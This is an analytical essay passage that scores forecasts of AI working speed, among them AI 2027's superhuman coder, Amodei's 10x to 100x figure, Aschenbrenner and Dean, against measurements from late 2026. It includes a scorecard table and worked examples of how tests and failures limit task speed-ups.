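In AI 2027's scenario, the 200,000 copies of the "superhuman coder" running in March 2027 amount to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Lifland and Jurkovic define this speed by the time the AI takes to complete coding tasks, which must average a thirtieth of what the company's best engineer needs. They say it need not write or think 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

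An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as an engineer may not finish a task 30 times sooner. To finish an eight-hour task 30 times sooner, it has 16 minutes for everything, including tests and failed attempts. Suppose it needs as many words as the engineer, so thinking alone takes 16 minutes per attempt. Each attempt also includes five minutes of tests, and one in five fails. If checking whether an attempt succeeded takes no time, a success takes an average of 26 minutes, a speed-up of about 18x. An agent could make up the difference by taking fewer steps than the engineer, which METR considers the main reason agents finish sooner.

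In early 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that agents were already about five times faster than people on average, which left a further factor of six. METR still describes them only as "several times faster", and their lead over a company's best engineer is probably smaller. *Timelines Forecast* acknowledges that programmers wait for things like compiling but expects AI to work around most such delays. That looks optimistic, given that agents in 2026 spent 22% to 62% of their run time on things outside the model.

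Lifland later found a mistake in the speed part of the forecast. He had estimated that going from human speed and cost to the required speed and numbers would take about seven months. In a note added in December 2025, he wrote that the right method would have given about nine months using results from RE-Bench, or nearly two years using Epoch AI's data on falling prices. The corrected method treats an agent ten times faster as worth 100 ordinary copies, so 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster, count as 30 × 30² = 27,000 times the labour.

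The expected date has moved both later and earlier. At publication, March 2027 was already earlier than the authors' own medians, which were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. In May 2025, Lifland revised the two models behind the forecast, which moved one model's median from 2027 to 2029 and the other's from 2028 to 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

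An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require any particular speed, so the earlier date isn't evidence that agents will finish tasks 30 times faster by then.

AI 2027 predicts much smaller gains in research than in coding. Its 50,000 sped-up coders make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because research also needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. In September, 300,000 copies think 50 times faster than people and are better researchers than anyone alive, yet progress is only about 50 times faster.

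One of these research forecasts can now be checked. In the scenario, OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI than without it by early 2026. Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration as late as October, which suggests the forecast was too high, although DeepMind may not be typical. The scenario's forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote it.

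### A hundred times human speed

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes "powerful AI" that can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The speed is part of his definition of powerful AI, so it has no separate date.

Current models fall below, within or above that range depending on the human activity used for comparison, which the essay doesn't specify. They read thousands of times faster than people do, far above 100x. Compared with people thinking in words, they produce text less than 10 times as fast at normal speed and around 18 times as fast in Fable 5.2's fast mode. Fable 5.1 is 47 times faster than a fast typist, well inside the range.

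Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in 2026, repeats the definition and says that powerful AI could be one to two years away. It then says, in a single sentence, that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that they could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These two figures and the one in the definition are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different kinds of work.

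Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected speeds of about 100 times human speed in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He started with automated AI researchers working at about five times human speed and argued that a company could reach the higher speed by running only a million of them. He expected this not long after AI could automate AI research, which he thought plausible by 2027. His calculation uses Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed, so delays between chips limit this speedup too.

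### The scores in December 2026

| Forecast | Made | Due | Nearest value in late 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: 5x human words per minute (0.5x to 20x) | 2023 | 2030 | 5.6x to 7.4x | Not due; median already reached |
| Steinhardt: 125x at five times the cost | 2023 | 2030 | About 18x at twice the price | Not due; well short |
| Steinhardt: several human-equivalent days between corrections | 2023 | 2030 | Over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed a person | Not due; short in software, perhaps met in mathematics |
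| Amodei: 10x to 100x human speed | 2024 | No fixed date; 2026 at the earliest | Reading: thousands of times faster; writing: 6x to 7x | Above the range for reading, below it for writing |
| Aschenbrenner: about 100x | 2024 | Soon after AI automates AI research | 6x to 7x, or about 18x in fast mode | Not due; well short |
| Dean: 230 to 430 tokens per second | 2025 | During 2027 | 45 to 69, or about 155 in fast mode | Not due; needs a large jump |
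| Dean: 300,000 to 600,000 copies | 2025 | During 2027 | 10,000 agents on one problem | Not due; no comparable count |
| AI 2027: coding tasks done 30 times sooner | 2025 | March 2027 | "Several times faster" when successful | Not due; probably well short |
| AI 2027: algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast | 2025 | Early 2026 | No significant acceleration at DeepMind | Probably too high |

### Did speed forecasts err in the same direction as capability forecasts?

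Forecasts of what AI could do have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

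The record is less one-sided over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close, except on Cybench, a cybersecurity test where models scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

Speed forecasts don't show the same general bias towards underestimating progress. Steinhardt's may turn out slightly low, while Dean's and Aschenbrenner's look too high. One reason may be that speed doesn't always rise with ability. Anthropic's models improved enormously after 2024 without writing any faster, so someone who correctly predicted rapid progress in ability but assumed that speed would keep pace would have been wrong about speed.

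Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in AI 2027. If token rates advanced at that pace, the scenario's March 2027 speed milestones would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. But the estimate covers measures such as capabilities and revenue, and token rates seem to be further behind.

### Why the em forecasts were so much higher

Hanson and Bostrom expected or considered speeds of 1,000x to 1,000,000x, while the forecasts for language models went no higher than around 100x. Even Dean's fastest example, 1,350 tokens per second, is only about 100x the scenario's human rate. Much of the difference comes from the forecasters' starting points. Hanson compared the physical speeds of nerves and circuits, then asked which speed would suit a society of ems. Steinhardt and Dean started from the chips and neural networks of their own time, which run far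 below those physical limits.

Hanson's figure remains untested because no one has built a brain emulation, and the slower speeds of language models don't refute it. But applying it directly to language models would have overestimated their speed by a factor of more than 100.

Most of that error comes from the token rate. In the eight-hour example, an agent thinking at Fable 5.1's 7.4x would finish about 5.5 times as fast as the engineer. If it thought at 30x, it would finish 18 times as fast. At 1,000x, it would finish about 70 times as fast, because it would spend nearly all its time running tests and repeating them after failures. Slow output is therefore the main limit today, but reliability and outside delays would prevent a thousandfold speed-up on the task even with much faster output.

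Forecasters of language-model speed generally allowed for those delays. Steinhardt listed the cost of experiments and the need for human oversight as obstacles, and Amodei put the speed of the outside world first in his list of limits on what intelligence can achieve. Hanson made similar allowances for factories. He had less reason to discuss reliability, since an em would be as reliable as the person it copied.
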